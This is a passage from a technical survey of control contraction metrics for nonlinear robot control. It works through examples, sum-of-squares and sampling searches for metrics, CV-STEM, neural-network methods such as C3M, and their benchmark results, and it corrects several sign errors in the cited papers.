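**The metric.** Try W = I. Both W and B are constant, so C2 holds. The vectors with ηᵀB = 0 are multiples of (1, 0), and for these C1 reduces to 2(−1 − 3x1²) + 2λ < 0. This is true at every state for any λ below 1. (The preprint prints the derivative here as ∂f1/∂x2. It should be ∂f1/∂x1.)

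**The multiplier.** The matrix that has to be negative definite is

(−2 − 6x1² + 2λ, 2x2; 2x2, 2λ − ρ)

The worst case is x1 = 0, where ρ has to exceed 2λ + 2x2²/(1 − λ). Manchester and Slotine choose ρ = 1 + 2x2². This works for λ = 0, but for any positive λ the required ρ grows faster than 2x2² and exceeds their choice at large x2. Their ρ supports a rate of 0.09 for |x2| up to 2 and only 0.005 for |x2| up to 10 (our own arithmetic). It therefore gives no uniform exponential rate, although the metric allows one. Doubling ρ to 2 + 4x2² gives λ = 0.5 at every state.

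**The control law.** The gain is K = −½ρBᵀ = (0, −1 − 2x2²). Because the metric is constant, the geodesic is the straight line from x\* to x, and the integral becomes

u = u\* − ∫ (1 + 2z²) dz, from z = x2\* to x2
u = u\* − (x2 − x2\*) − ⅔(x2³ − x2\*³)

This formula is exact and needs no geodesic solver. *Output-Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems using Control Contraction Metrics and Convex Optimization* (2014) notes that whenever the metric is constant and ρ is a polynomial, the correction is a difference of two polynomials.

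Suppose the state starts at (1, 2) and the target is the origin with u\* = 0. The first control is −2 − ⅔ · 8 = −7.33. Since M = I, κ = 1, so the distance to the target never exceeds its starting value of √5 ≈ 2.24. At t = 4 the bound is 2.24 exp(−2) ≈ 0.30. Integrating the equations numerically gives a true distance of about 0.034, roughly a ninth of the bound. Holding the first control constant for more than 0.55 time units would push x2 below −2, farther from its target than where it started (our own arithmetic).

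A faster guaranteed rate requires a larger multiplier and so a larger input. For each rate, the table uses the smallest allowed ρ and the same start and target. We calculated the values ourselves.

| λ | Smallest ρ | First control | Error bound at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 + 2.67x2² | −4.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1 + 4x2² | −6.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 + 8x2² | −12.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 + 20x2² | −28.5 | 0.06 |

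The control may still require an integral when the metric is constant. *Tie-Line Scheduling Using Real-Time Contraction Metrics* (2026) applies the same geodesic law to power grids and, for a constant metric, replaces the integral with K(x)(x − x\*), the gain at the current state times the whole error. The two agree if K is constant along the line, but here they differ. The shortcut gives a first control of −18. It can also be too weak. For example, with the robot at (−1, 0) and the reference passing through (1, 10), the distance between them grows under the shortcut and shrinks under the integral (our own arithmetic).

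The signs in a formula also need checking before it is coded. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (Lopez and Slotine, 2019) has a minus sign in front of an integral whose integrand is already negative. As printed, the formula gives +7.33 here, which drives x2 away from zero.

### Geodesics that bend

When the metric varies with the state, the geodesic is a curve and the controller has to find it numerically at every sample. *Nonlinear Stabilization via Control Contraction Metrics* (Leung and Manchester, 2016) writes each coordinate of the curve as a polynomial in s and adjusts the coefficients to minimise the energy, the integral of the squared speed under the metric. Finding the curve is simpler than model predictive control, which plans a whole trajectory at each step, because the curve does not have to obey the robot's dynamics.

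Manchester and Slotine's test system has three states, and its metric is quadratic in one of them. A linear controller designed at the origin worked from (5, 5, 5) but failed from (4, 4, 6), and the predictive controller found no solution from (9, 9, 9). The CCM controller succeeded from both (4, 4, 6) and (9, 9, 9). However, they report that the metric has no uniform bounds, so no single κ holds for the whole state space. An engineer who needs a distance in metres has to compute κ for a bounded region.

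Leung and Manchester needed 8 to 25 milliseconds to compute each geodesic on a 2012 laptop, with longer times when the starting state was further from the target. Gessow and Lopez (2025), in *Analysis of the Geometric Heat Flow Equation*, call this computation time a major obstacle to using such controllers in practice. Their method lets an initial curve relax towards a geodesic as heat spreads along a rod. They prove that it always converges, and that it converges exponentially if the curvature of the metric is not too positive. On the same three-state system it took 3 to 6 milliseconds, against 5 to 23 for their reimplementation of the older method. Their simulation updated the control every 10 milliseconds, so only the newer method would have been fast enough for distant starts. On a surface with rapid ripples, both methods took more than two minutes.

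*Continuous-time Dynamic Realization for Nonlinear Stabilization via Control Contraction Metrics* (2019) instead spreads the geodesic computation over time. Its controller stores a curve as an internal state and keeps moving it towards the geodesic. Neural network controllers can avoid geodesics altogether, as a later section explains.

Two states may also have several shortest paths between them, like the meridians that join the poles of a globe. The control then has more than one possible value and can jump. The states where this happens form a set of zero volume, and the proof for continuous feedback assumes that the robot spends no time there. The sampled version does not need this assumption because it can use any of the shortest paths.

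A numerical solver can also return a path that is not the shortest. Gessow and Lopez note that a geodesic need not be the shortest path, just as the long way round a great circle is also a geodesic. According to Manchester and Slotine, starting from a longer path does not change the rate λ but may increase the overshoot. If the solver switches to a longer path at a later sample, however, it undoes part of the progress. One safeguard suggested by the proof is to carry the previous curve forward with the model, compare its length with that of the new curve, and keep the shorter one.

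### The smallest control that is enough

The geodesic also supports a second way of computing the control. Let E be the squared geodesic distance between x\* and x. Its rate of change depends only on what happens at the two ends of the geodesic. With γ′ for dγ/ds,

½ dE/dt = γ′(1)ᵀM(x)(f(x) + B(x)u) − γ′(0)ᵀM(x\*)(dx\*/dt)

Zhao and colleagues print this formula correctly. Two of the papers by Manchester and Slotine print the right-hand side with the wrong sign, so a program that used their version would choose inputs that increase the distance.

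The controller has to achieve dE/dt ≤ −2λE. This is a single linear inequality in u, and the CCM condition ensures that some u satisfies it. The minimum-effort controller picks the one closest to u\*. Let a be the value of ½ dE/dt + λE when u = u\*, and let b = B(x)ᵀM(x)γ′(1). If a ≤ 0, the controller applies u\* unchanged. Otherwise it applies

u = u\* − a b/|b|²

In the two-state example at (1, 2) with λ = 0.5, a = 4.5 and b = (2), so the minimum-effort law gives a control of −2.25, compared with −7.33 from the integral law (our own arithmetic). Both laws guarantee the same rate. The integral law uses a larger control because its multiplier has to cover the worst value of x1, while the minimum-effort law uses the actual value. The drawback of the minimum-effort law is that it reduces the distance only as much as the bound requires, so the true error stays closer to the bound.

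For a motor limited to inputs between −5 and 5, this difference determines whether the first control is possible. *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020) includes such limits in the optimisation as a set of allowed inputs. However, the CCM condition assumes unlimited inputs, so the restricted problem may have no solution at some states. Zhao and colleagues restate a bound, proportional to the distance from the reference, on the size of the minimum-effort correction. A planner can use such a bound to reserve enough of the motor's range for feedback.

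The law also tolerates some error in the geodesic. Manchester and Slotine observe in their 2014 paper that a large enough input reduces the distance as long as the estimated direction of b is within 90 degrees of the true direction. For a robot with one input, the estimate of b needs only the correct sign.

### Which robots have a metric

Feedback linearisable systems are the main class for which theory supplies a metric. A smooth change of coordinates ξ = φ(x) and a change of input turn such a system into a controllable linear one. Manchester and Slotine prove that M = ΦᵀXΦ then satisfies the CCM condition, where Φ = ∂φ/∂x and X is a constant metric for the linear system. They also construct a metric for mechanical systems with a motor for every degree of freedom, such as a standard robot arm. The two-state example has a CCM but is not feedback linearisable where x2 = 0, so the class of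 systems with a metric is larger than the feedback linearisable class.

The formula does not ensure a useful κ, because the bounds on M carry over from X only if the singular values of Φ are bounded above and away from zero. The wheeled robot is feedback linearisable while it moves, with coordinates (p, q, v cos θ, v sin θ), and the singular values of Φ are 1 and v. Changing coordinates can multiply κ by up to 4 for speeds between 0.5 and 2 m/s, and by up to 20 if the range starts at 0.1 m/s (our own arithmetic).

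No metric works at v = 0. If the robot is at rest with θ = 0 and u = 0, then Ẇ = 0. For η = (0, 1, 0, 0), ηᵀB and ηᵀA are both zero, and the left side of the dual CCM condition is 2λW_22. This is positive for every W, so the condition fails. Physically, a parked robot cannot correct a small sideways error to first order. The same test rules out a CCM for the system in the background section that could not reach its target at (3, √3) from the origin. At that system's resting state (4, 0) with u = −8, a gap in x2 grows at rate 2 whatever the input (our own arithmetic).

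C1 and C2 together are even more restrictive. For the wheeled robot, C2 prevents W from depending on heading or speed. Turning the robot by 180° reverses the sign of every term in C1 except 2λW. Adding the inequalities for the two headings gives 4λ ηᵀWη < 0, which is impossible (our derivation). A designer therefore has to either restrict the range of headings to keep the simple gain K(x), or use the weaker form of C2 with a gain that depends on u.

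Sources disagree on whether failing to find a metric shows that a system cannot be stabilised. Lopez and Slotine call the existence of a metric necessary and sufficient for stabilisability. Manchester and Slotine wrote in 2014 that they did not expect their conditions to be necessary in general, and they proved necessity only for particular classes. Under this narrower claim, which is safer to rely on, the robot may still be controllable by other means when a solver finds no W.

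## Solving for the metric when the constraints are infinite in number

The CCM conditions are linear in the dual metric W, so the search for W is convex and a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. But a computer cannot solve the problem directly, because W is a matrix function that generally cannot be described by a finite list of numbers, and the inequality imposes a separate constraint at each of infinitely many states. Manchester and Slotine call the conditions "convex but infinite-dimensional". Practical methods replace the function with a finite set of coefficients, the states with a finite set of samples, or both. Sampling the states usually leaves the engineer without a proof of stability.

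### What the search needs from the model

Let B⊥(x) be an annihilator of B, a matrix whose columns span the directions η with ηᵀB = 0. For the wheeled robot, whose inputs drive only the last two states, B⊥ can be an identity block above a block of zeros. In terms of W, conditions C1 and C2 from the previous section are then

B⊥ᵀ(−∂_f W + (∂f/∂x)W + W(∂f/∂x)ᵀ + 2λW)B⊥ < 0
∂_b W − (∂b/∂x)W − W(∂b/∂x)ᵀ = 0, for every column b of B

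The drift f sets the direction in which W is differentiated, and the Jacobian of f multiplies W. B determines B⊥, and the derivatives of B appear in the second condition. Every quantity except W and λ comes from the model, so an engineer cannot write the constraints without a model.

Recordings of the robot give dx/dt at the states it visited, but the conditions also depend on the derivatives of f. A fitted model can match the values of f closely and still get its derivatives wrong. For example, an error of 0.01 sin(100x) in f never exceeds 0.01, but its derivative reaches 1, which is enough to cancel a contraction rate of 1 (our own arithmetic).

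### Polynomials and sums of squares

The usual first step is to write W as a combination of known functions with unknown coefficients, for example all polynomials up to degree 2 in the state. This makes the number of unknowns finite and keeps the constraints linear in the coefficients, but there are still infinitely many constraints.

If f and B are polynomials too, sum-of-squares programming can handle all the states at once. The two-state example from the previous section, dx1/dt = −x1 − x1³ + x2² and dx2/dt = u, shows how. With W = I, ρ = 2 + 4x2² and λ = 0.5, the matrix that has to be positive definite is

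(1 + 6x1², −2x2; −2x2, 1 + 4x2²)

Multiplying it on both sides by a vector of new variables (y1, y2) gives an ordinary polynomial, which equals

(y1 − 2x2y2)² + 6x1²y1² + y2²

A sum of squares cannot be negative, and this one is zero only when y is zero, so a single line proves the inequality at every state in the plane. Anyone can check it by expanding the brackets (our own arithmetic).

To find such an expression automatically, a program writes the polynomial as ZᵀQZ, where Z is a vector of monomials (here y1, y2, x1y1 and x2y2) and Q is a symmetric matrix of numbers. If Q has no negative eigenvalue, the polynomial is a sum of squares. Matching coefficients on the two sides gives linear equations relating Q to the coefficients of W and ρ. The search then becomes a semidefinite programme, which optimises a linear objective over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Good solvers exist for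 such programmes.

The result is a proof about the model, provided that Q has no negative eigenvalue. Aylward and colleagues warn that solvers compute Q in floating-point arithmetic and can get the sign of a near-zero eigenvalue wrong. In the example above, Q has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. By our own arithmetic, asking for λ = 0.4 with the same ρ raises the smallest eigenvalue to 0.16, far above rounding error, so it is safer to request slightly less than the best achievable rate.

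Aylward and colleagues also recommend checking the eigenvalues of the resulting matrices over a range of states. With slightly negative damping, the trajectories of the Van der Pol oscillator settle into a cycle, so no contraction metric exists. In their tests with damping parameters of −0.01 and −0.001, however, the solver gave only a numerical warning instead of reporting that the problem was infeasible, and the eigenvalue check revealed the failure.

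A failed search does not prove that no metric exists, and the natural response is to raise the degree. For a two-state model of a jet engine with its controller, Aylward and colleagues found no metric of degree 0 or 2, but a degree-4 search succeeded in about half a second. The best rate they could certify was λ ≈ 0.41. A search can also miss a metric of the degree it covers, because some polynomials are never negative and yet are not sums of squares.

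Many robots also have equations that contain sines and cosines, so they fall outside the polynomial class. An engineer can replace sin θ with θ − θ³/6, which is off by at most 0.008 for headings within 1 radian of straight ahead. The certificate then applies to the approximate model, and the difference from the real robot is added to the model error d. The approximation's slope is less accurate, with an error of up to 0.04 (our own arithmetic).

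### A three-state system solved in under a second

Manchester and Slotine used a sum-of-squares search to find the metric for the three-state system mentioned in the previous section:

dx1/dt = −x1 + x3
dx2/dt = x1² − x2 − 2x1x3 + x3
dx3/dt = −x2 + u

A controller that is optimal near the origin and stabilising far from it is hard to find with control Lyapunov functions, because the set of such functions for a given system need not be convex. With a dual metric, it takes two extra linear constraints. The first step is to design a linear-quadratic regulator, the linear feedback that minimises a weighted sum of squared state and squared input, for the system linearised at the origin. Solving the regulator's design equation gives a matrix P. The two constraints, W(0) = P⁻¹ and ρ(0) = 2, then make the CCM gain at the origin equal to the regulator's gain.

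They allowed the entries of W to be quadratic in x1 and x2, and ρ to be quadratic in x1. By our count, that leaves 32 free coefficients after the two constraints at the origin fix the others. They chose the feasible metric with the smallest sum of absolute values of W's coefficients, which favours a metric with few terms. With λ = 0.5, the semidefinite programme took about 0.4 seconds on a desktop computer.

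Starting from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the CCM and linear-quadratic controllers behaved almost identically. From (9, 9, 9), the CCM controller succeeded but the linear-quadratic controller diverged after about 2 seconds. Near the origin, x1 − x2 decays at rate 1 regardless of the input, so no controller can guarantee a faster rate (our own arithmetic). The chosen rate was not far below this limit. This metric has no global κ because the programme did not impose uniform bounds on W. Adding eigenvalue bounds over the operating region to the constraints would give a κ for that region.

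### Grids and kernels

Gridding imposes the inequality only at chosen states. Each grid point adds one small linear matrix inequality, which requires a matrix that is linear in the unknowns to have no eigenvalue of the wrong sign. The dynamics need not be polynomial as long as a program can evaluate f, B and their derivatives at each point, so the method also suits a neural network model with smooth units.

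Checking the constraints on a grid proves that they hold at the grid points, but not between them. For example, if dx/dt = −x − 0.3 sin(2πx) and M = 1, the test passes at every integer with a rate of 2.9, but at x = 0.5 a small gap between trajectories grows at rate 0.88 (our own arithmetic). Extending this proof to the whole region requires a bound on how fast the eigenvalues can change between grid points.

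Kernel methods also sample the constraints, but they don't require choosing a polynomial degree. In *Learning Stabilizable Nonlinear Dynamics with Contraction-Based Regularization*, Singh, Richards and colleagues (2019) take the entries of W from a space of functions generated by a kernel, which measures how similar two states are. They prove that the best W in this infinite-dimensional space is a finite combination of kernels centred on the sampled states and of those kernels' derivatives. Sampling is then the only approximation, apart from an assumption about B.

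Singh and colleagues assume that B has a block of zeros above an invertible block. They need this assumption because the second CCM condition is an equation, and a small margin can make up for the gaps between samples only when the condition is an inequality. Under the assumption, the condition requires only that one block of W not depend on the directly actuated states, and they build this into W exactly.

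The exact form of W grows with the number of sampled states. For Singh and colleagues' planar drone, which has six states and two inputs, each sampled state adds 127 coefficients, or 127,000 for a thousand samples (our own arithmetic). Singh and colleagues replace the kernels with a fixed number of randomly chosen sine and cosine functions, so the number of unknowns no longer depends on the number of samples.

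The problem is harder when the dynamics f must be learned from data at the same time. The inequality multiplies f by the dual metric W, so the joint search is not convex. One method alternates between fitting f with W fixed and fitting W with f fixed. Each step is convex, but the alternation can lose feasibility, so the method allows temporary constraint violations so that it can continue.

Singh and colleagues justify the sampling by continuity, since an inequality that holds strictly at a point also holds nearby. Continuity alone does not determine how far from the point it holds, so their W is not a certificate for the region. They present the constraint as a way of steering the fit towards models that a controller can track, and the evidence supports that more modest aim. In simulation, with 100 training points, all 120 trajectories planned with the constrained model could be tracked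 with bounded error, while many planned with ordinary regression models went unstable. The tracking controller in those tests was a time-varying linear-quadratic regulator, so the results provide little evidence of how well a CCM controller built from the sampled W would perform.

### CV-STEM: solving at one state at a time

A more radical approach is to compute a matrix W only for the robot's current state, instead of finding W as a function. Tsukamoto and Chung (2020) do this in *Robust Controller Design for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems via Convex Optimization*, computing a new matrix at each update. Their method is called CV-STEM (convex optimisation-based steady-state tracking error minimisation).

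It needs a known model with f written as A(x)x, which is always possible if f is continuously differentiable and zero at the origin. With more than one state variable there are many ways to do it. The product x1x2, for example, can count as x2 times x1 or as x1 times x2. The matrix A(x) takes the place of the Jacobian, and the feedback is simply

u = u\* − R⁻¹BᵀM(x − x\*)

where R is a matrix of weights on the inputs. There is no geodesic to compute. The rate of change of W is approximated by the difference between the new W and the previous one, divided by the time step.

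The programme also looks for a good metric where a plain feasibility search would accept any. The lasting error under disturbances has a bound that grows with m_high/m_low, the square of κ, and this ratio is not a convex function of W. Tsukamoto and Chung introduce scalars ν and χ and require

I ≤ νW ≤ χI

so that χ bounds the ratio. They treat νW as a single unknown, which makes the constraints linear and lets the solver minimise an objective that increases with χ. The same device works in a sum-of-squares or grid search.

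CV-STEM does not prove stability before the robot moves. It solves for the metric at one state and one moment at a time, but the stability theorem assumes that the constraints hold along the whole trajectory, with bounds m_low and m_high that cover every future W. Tsukamoto and Chung minimise the ratio "greedily" at the current step because the true bounds depend on matrices not yet computed. The programme could also be infeasible at a state the robot has not yet reached.

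In their simulation of a spacecraft's attitude, each programme took just under 1 second to solve on a laptop, too slow for the baseline simulation's control updates every 0.1 seconds. Less frequent updates were enough, however, as the steady-state error stayed below that of three other controllers with up to 35 seconds between updates. A drone could not wait that long, because it has to correct its attitude many times a second. The guaranteed rate was only 0.001 per second, at which the initial error bound shrinks by 5% over the 50-second run (our own arithmetic). The good tracking is therefore evidence that the controller works, but it hardly tests the guarantee.

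Later versions of CV-STEM let W depend on the reference as well. In *Learning-based Robust Motion Planning with Guaranteed Stability* (2021), the metric is a function of x, x\* and u\*, and a second convex programme finds the gain for each combination. For the wheeled robot, the metric then has ten arguments instead of four, so tabulating it in advance would take far more computation. Tsukamoto and colleagues describe an alternative in which W depends on the robot's state alone. The design must then achieve a rate of λ + Lκ to guarantee λ, where L bounds how fast the terms left out of A(x) vary. With L = 0.1 and κ = 4, the extra rate is 0.4 per second (our own arithmetic). *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control* (2021) returns to integrating the gain from x\* to x, which allows a state-dependent metric without that correction.

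### How the cost grows with the number of states

Suppose the list Z contains every product of one y variable and one monomial in x of degree at most 2, which covers inequalities of degree up to 4 in the state. There are C(n+2, 2) such monomials in n variables, so Q has n·C(n+2, 2) rows. The table compares this with a grid of ten points per axis, using our own calculations.

| States n | Rows of Q | Coefficients to match | Grid points |
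|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 210 | 10³ |
| 6 | 168 | 4,410 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 660 | 55,055 | 10¹⁰ |
| 12 | 1,092 | 141,960 | 10¹² |

The number of matched coefficients, in the third column, often stops a sum-of-squares search. A standard interior-point solver stores a square matrix with one row per matched coefficient, which takes about 0.16 gigabytes for six states, 24 for ten and 161 for twelve. For the grid, testing a finished metric at a million points per second would take almost three hours for ten states and twelve days for twelve, and using all those points as constraints in the search is infeasible.

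At a fixed degree, the size of a sum-of-squares problem grows polynomially with the number of states n, since the number of rows is n(n+1)(n+2)/2. Going from six states to twelve multiplies the number of rows by 6.5, whereas it multiplies the number of grid points by a million. Tsukamoto and Chung write that the problem's size "grows exponentially with the number of variables and basis functions", and the later tutorial by Tsukamoto and colleagues repeats this. Growth does become exponential if the degree has to rise in step with the number of states. Their practical complaint is still fair even at a fixed degree, because a problem with twelve states takes 161 gigabytes, which is too much for many laboratories.

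Structure in the robot's equations can shrink both Q and the grid. A drone's dynamics in open air do not depend on its position, so W need not depend on the three position coordinates. That cuts Q from 1,092 rows to 660 and the grid from 10¹² points to 10⁹. Using the annihilator instead of the multiplier ρ removes more rows, because the inequality then involves only n − m directions for m inputs (our own arithmetic).

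All of this work except CV-STEM's takes place before the robot moves. The controller must also search for a geodesic at every control update, but the computation this takes grows more slowly with the number of states. If each coordinate of the curve is a polynomial of degree 6 with fixed ends, the search has 15 unknowns for three states and 60 for twelve (our own arithmetic). The search times of 3 to 25 milliseconds reported in the previous section were for only three states. Tsukamoto and colleagues describe CCMs as more general than CV-STEM but slower at computing u. That comparison holds only if M is already available at each state. When CV-STEM has to solve its programme online, that step is the slow part, and Tsukamoto and colleagues acknowledge that solving a programme at every instant is not always realistic.

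## Training a metric and a controller together as neural networks

The convex methods of the last two sections leave the controller out of the search, so the robot has to find a geodesic at every control update. They also require equations of motion in a form the solver can handle. Sun, Jha and Fan (2020), in *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*, gave up convexity to avoid both restrictions. Their method, C3M (Certified Control using Contraction Metric), trains neural networks for the dual metric W and the controller together, with the contraction inequality as the training objective. Later work on joint training builds on C3M.

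C3M assumes the dynamics are known, so that a program can evaluate f, B and their derivatives at any state. Training needs no rollouts (simulated runs of the robot), because the contraction inequality concerns one state at one moment. Each training sample is a triple (x, x\*, u\*) of a state, a reference state and a reference control, drawn at random from ranges the designer chooses.

### Properties built into the networks

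The dual metric has the form

W(x) = C(x)ᵀC(x) + w·I

where a network with 128 hidden units outputs the square matrix C(x), and w is a fixed positive number. CᵀC has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of W is at least w, whatever the network's weights are. W is therefore a valid dual metric even before training, with m_high at most 1/w. Sun and colleagues set w = 0.1 and penalised eigenvalues of W above 10. If the trained W stays within both limits, κ is at most 10 (our own arithmetic).

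The controller is

u = u\* + G2(x, x\*) tanh(G1(x, x\*)(x − x\*))

where two more networks output the matrices G1 and G2. The correction vanishes when x = x\*, so the controller returns u\* and the reference is a trajectory of the closed loop. Without this property, the robot could converge to some other trajectory.

Because u is an explicit function of the state, integrating its gain K = ∂u/∂x along any path gives the same control, so the controller doesn't need to compute a geodesic. Requiring this path independence would make the convex search nonconvex, but C3M's search is already nonconvex.

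### The four loss terms

The direct term penalises violations of the contraction inequality for the closed loop,

Ṁ + M(A + BK) + (A + BK)ᵀM + 2λM < 0, with M = W⁻¹

A second term penalises eigenvalues of W above the upper limit. The other two are auxiliary terms that depend on W alone. One penalises violations of C1 in its annihilator form. The other penalises violations of the weaker version of C2, which requires the equality only in the directions orthogonal to the inputs:

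B⊥ᵀ(∂_b W − (∂b/∂x)W − W(∂b/∂x)ᵀ)B⊥ = 0

If B is a block of zeros above an invertible block, the designer can construct W to satisfy this equation exactly, as in the kernel method of the previous section, and drop the term.

C3M penalises a matrix S for failing to be positive definite by drawing random unit vectors p and averaging max(0, −pᵀSp). The paper mistakenly prints "min" instead of "max", which would make the penalty zero for any vector that reveals a violation.

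Random vectors also often miss narrow violations when the state has many dimensions. Suppose one eigenvalue of S is −0.01 and the others are 1. About 6% of random directions reveal the violation in two dimensions, one in 2,400 in four, and one in four billion in ten (our arithmetic). Computing the smallest eigenvalue always finds it, so an engineer should at least use eigenvalues to test the trained networks.

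### Why the direct term needs help

In theory the direct term is enough, but when Sun and colleagues trained with it alone, the loss stayed high and the inequality held at only about 1% of points. Adding the auxiliary terms raised this to nearly 100%. *Enhanced Robust Tracking Control* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the size of the search space. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) attributes it to the product of the metric and the gain in the inequality, so each can be evaluated during training only against the current version of the other.

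The linear example from the section on computing the control shows what can go wrong:

dx1/dt = x1 + x2, dx2/dt = u

Suppose training starts at W = I with λ = 0.5, and the optimiser adjusts only the gain K = (k1, k2). The matrix that should be negative definite is

(3, 1 + k1; 1 + k1, 2k2 + 1)

The entry 3 does not depend on the gain, so no controller satisfies the inequality under this metric. The optimiser can still reduce the average penalty by moving k1 to −1 and making k2 very negative. At K = (−1, −100) the penalty is 0.16, down from 2 at K = 0, but the closed loop is unstable and errors in x1 grow at a rate of nearly 1. With k1 = −1, no value of k2 makes the loop stable (our arithmetic).

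For this system, C1 reduces to W_12 < −1.5 W_11, which does not involve the gain. The identity matrix violates this condition, so the auxiliary term moves W towards a valid metric however bad the current controller is. Once W reaches (1, −2; −2, 5), for example, the gain (−8, −4) satisfies the direct inequality.

The auxiliary terms do not have to reach zero. Sun and colleagues point out that C1 and C2 come from requiring contraction for inputs of any size, whereas a real robot's inputs are limited. A contracting controller may therefore exist even where these conditions fail.

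For some models, C1 cannot hold. If the wheeled robot's speed is an input instead of a state, the drift f is zero and the left side of C1 is 2λB⊥ᵀWB⊥, which is positive for every W. Sun and colleagues report that training on this model with only the direct term gave a poor controller. Making speed a state, with acceleration as the input, solved the problem.

### Benchmark results

Sun and colleagues tested C3M in simulation on nine systems, training for 20 passes over 130,000 samples. The table shows the four systems in their main comparison. The planar drone moves in a vertical plane, and the neural lander is a drone flying close to the ground. The baselines are the sum-of-squares (SoS) method from *Robust Feedback Motion Planning via Contraction Theory*, model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning (RL). Each cell gives the tracking error, then the computation time per control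 step in milliseconds.

| System | C3M | SoS | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar drone | 0.659 / 0.41 | 0.975 / 3.4 | 0.892 / 1,968 | 0.735 / 0.41 |
| Quadrotor | 0.772 / 0.40 | 1.103 / 12.6 | 0.977 / 3,535 | 1.416 / 0.40 |
| Neural lander | 0.588 / 0.36 | none | 0.713 / 3,385 | 0.793 / 0.36 |
| Segway | 0.704 / 0.29 | none | none | 1.408 / 0.29 |

Sun and colleagues calculate the tracking error by dividing the distance from the reference by its starting value and taking the area under the resulting curve. They report the 95th percentile over random test runs, and lower values are better. The paper's results list the quadrotor with nine states and three inputs, but its equations have ten states and four inputs.

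The sum-of-squares method could not handle the last two systems. The neural lander's model includes a four-layer network, fitted to flight data, for the aerodynamic force near the ground, and low-degree polynomials approximate such networks poorly. In the Segway's model, B does not have the block of zeros that the method requires. C3M can handle both systems because it only has to evaluate the dynamics and their gradients. However, C3M treats the lander's fitted network as exact.

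C3M had the lowest error on all four systems, but the comparison has limits. The MPC baseline used a general PyTorch library on a CPU, so its times of 2 to 3.5 seconds are a poor guide to how fast a dedicated solver could run. The RL baseline used the same controller architecture as C3M, so its times match, but it learned from a million simulated steps without access to the equations. On the wheeled robot, one of the five further systems, the RL baseline slightly outperformed C3M, with an error of 0.275 against 0.290.

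The Segway test is also easier than it looks because the reference never moves. It starts at rest upright, and the only reference control allowed is zero. The test therefore measures recovery to one resting state, as do the cart-pole and robot arm tests among the further systems (our reading of the test settings). The evidence that C3M can track varied paths comes from the drones, the wheeled robot and the pendulum.

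### Copying the solutions of a convex programme

A neural contraction metric is a network trained to reproduce metrics that a convex solver has already found. Tsukamoto and Chung (2020), in *Neural Contraction Metrics for Robust Estimation and Control*, introduced the idea to avoid solving a CV-STEM programme at every control update. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Simulate many trajectories and solve the programme at successive points along each, trying several values of λ.
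2. Factor each resulting metric as M = ΘᵀΘ with Θ upper triangular, and train a recurrent network to output the entries of Θ. For six states this means 21 numbers instead of 36.
3. On the robot, evaluate the network once per update and compute the feedback from its M.

Training is ordinary regression with a known correct answer for every sample, so the metric and controller do not have to improve together as they do in C3M. However, like CV-STEM, the method requires f to be written as A(x)x, and its samples cover only the neighbourhood of the simulated trajectories.

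Tsukamoto and Chung tested the network on a simulated spacecraft with six states and eight thrusters that had to pass between six round obstacles. For disturbances of size up to 0.15, they computed a tracking tube of radius 0.449. Both the network and the original CV-STEM controller stayed inside the tube, while a linear-quadratic regulator left it. The network used about 2% more control effort than CV-STEM. The radius depends on a value of κ computed from parameters averaged over 100 trajectories, but a bound that covers all of them would need the largest value instead of the average.

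Copying also introduces an error, and *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control* calculates its effect. Suppose the learned control differs from the exact one by at most ε0 + ε1·r, where r is the length of the path from the reference to the current state. Suppose also that an error in the control changes dx/dt by at most L times the error's size. The guaranteed rate then falls from λ to λ − Lε1κ. The constant ε0 acts like an extra disturbance of size Lε0, so it widens the tube.

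In the spacecraft example, λ = 0.58 and κ = 1.74. With B and the input weights scaled to have norm 1, the guaranteed rate stays positive only if the network's error in M is below 0.33. The programme's bound on the norm of M is about 621, so the error must stay below roughly 0.05% of that bound at every state (our own arithmetic). Tsukamoto and Chung report a small average squared error on normalised data, which does not limit the error at the worst state.

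### Training for a small tube

Neither C3M nor the copied metric is trained to keep a particular quantity, such as position, close to its planned value. Sharma, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2024), in *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics*, add this goal to the loss. The designer chooses an output z, for example the position alone, and training minimises a number α such that, once the effect of the starting error has faded,

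|z − z\*| ≤ αD

where D bounds the size of the disturbance. Two matrix inequalities produce this bound. With E the squared geodesic distance to the reference and μ another trained number, they imply

dE/dt ≤ −2λE + μD²
|z − z\*|² ≤ 2αλE + α(α − μ)D²

The first inequality makes E settle at or below μD²/(2λ). Substituting this value into the second inequality leaves α²D² on the right-hand side. The loss penalises violations of both matrix inequalities and keeps C3M's two auxiliary terms. It also includes α itself, so training minimises α too. After training, the designer can freeze the networks and minimise α again for a different output. If that output is the control input, the result shows how much of the motor's range to reserve for feedback.

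Code based on the paper needs two corrections. The paper's λ in the matrix inequalities is twice the rate used here, and its version of C1 has the wrong sign in front of ∂_f W.

Sharma and colleagues compared the method with C3M on four systems under random disturbances. On the quadrotor, the average position error fell from 0.051 with C3M to 0.032. On the other three systems, the improvement was small compared with the spread between runs. For example, the planar drone's error was 0.064 ± 0.042 with the method and 0.074 ± 0.047 with C3M.

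The tubes improved more than the tracking did. A planner found a path between obstacles for the planar drone with the smaller tube from Sharma and colleagues, but found none with C3M's tube. Their tube is smaller partly because it bounds only the position error, while C3M's bounds the error in all states together. A planner needs only the position bound to avoid obstacles, so the smaller tube is still useful. But both kinds of tube assume that the matrix inequalities hold, and Sharma and colleagues recorded violations about as often with both methods, in training and in testing. They describe this style of training as potentially data-inefficient and brittle.

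### Joint training in 2025 and 2026

Newer work keeps C3M's basic design and fixes particular weaknesses. *A Robust Neural Control Design for Multi-drone Slung Payload Manipulation* (2025) deals with actuator limits. C3M's tanh does not enforce a chosen limit, because the matrix G2 multiplies its output. The payload controller applies a second tanh to the finished correction, scaled to a chosen bound, and then adds the reference control. The total stays within the motor's limit if the planner keeps the reference control far enough below that limit.

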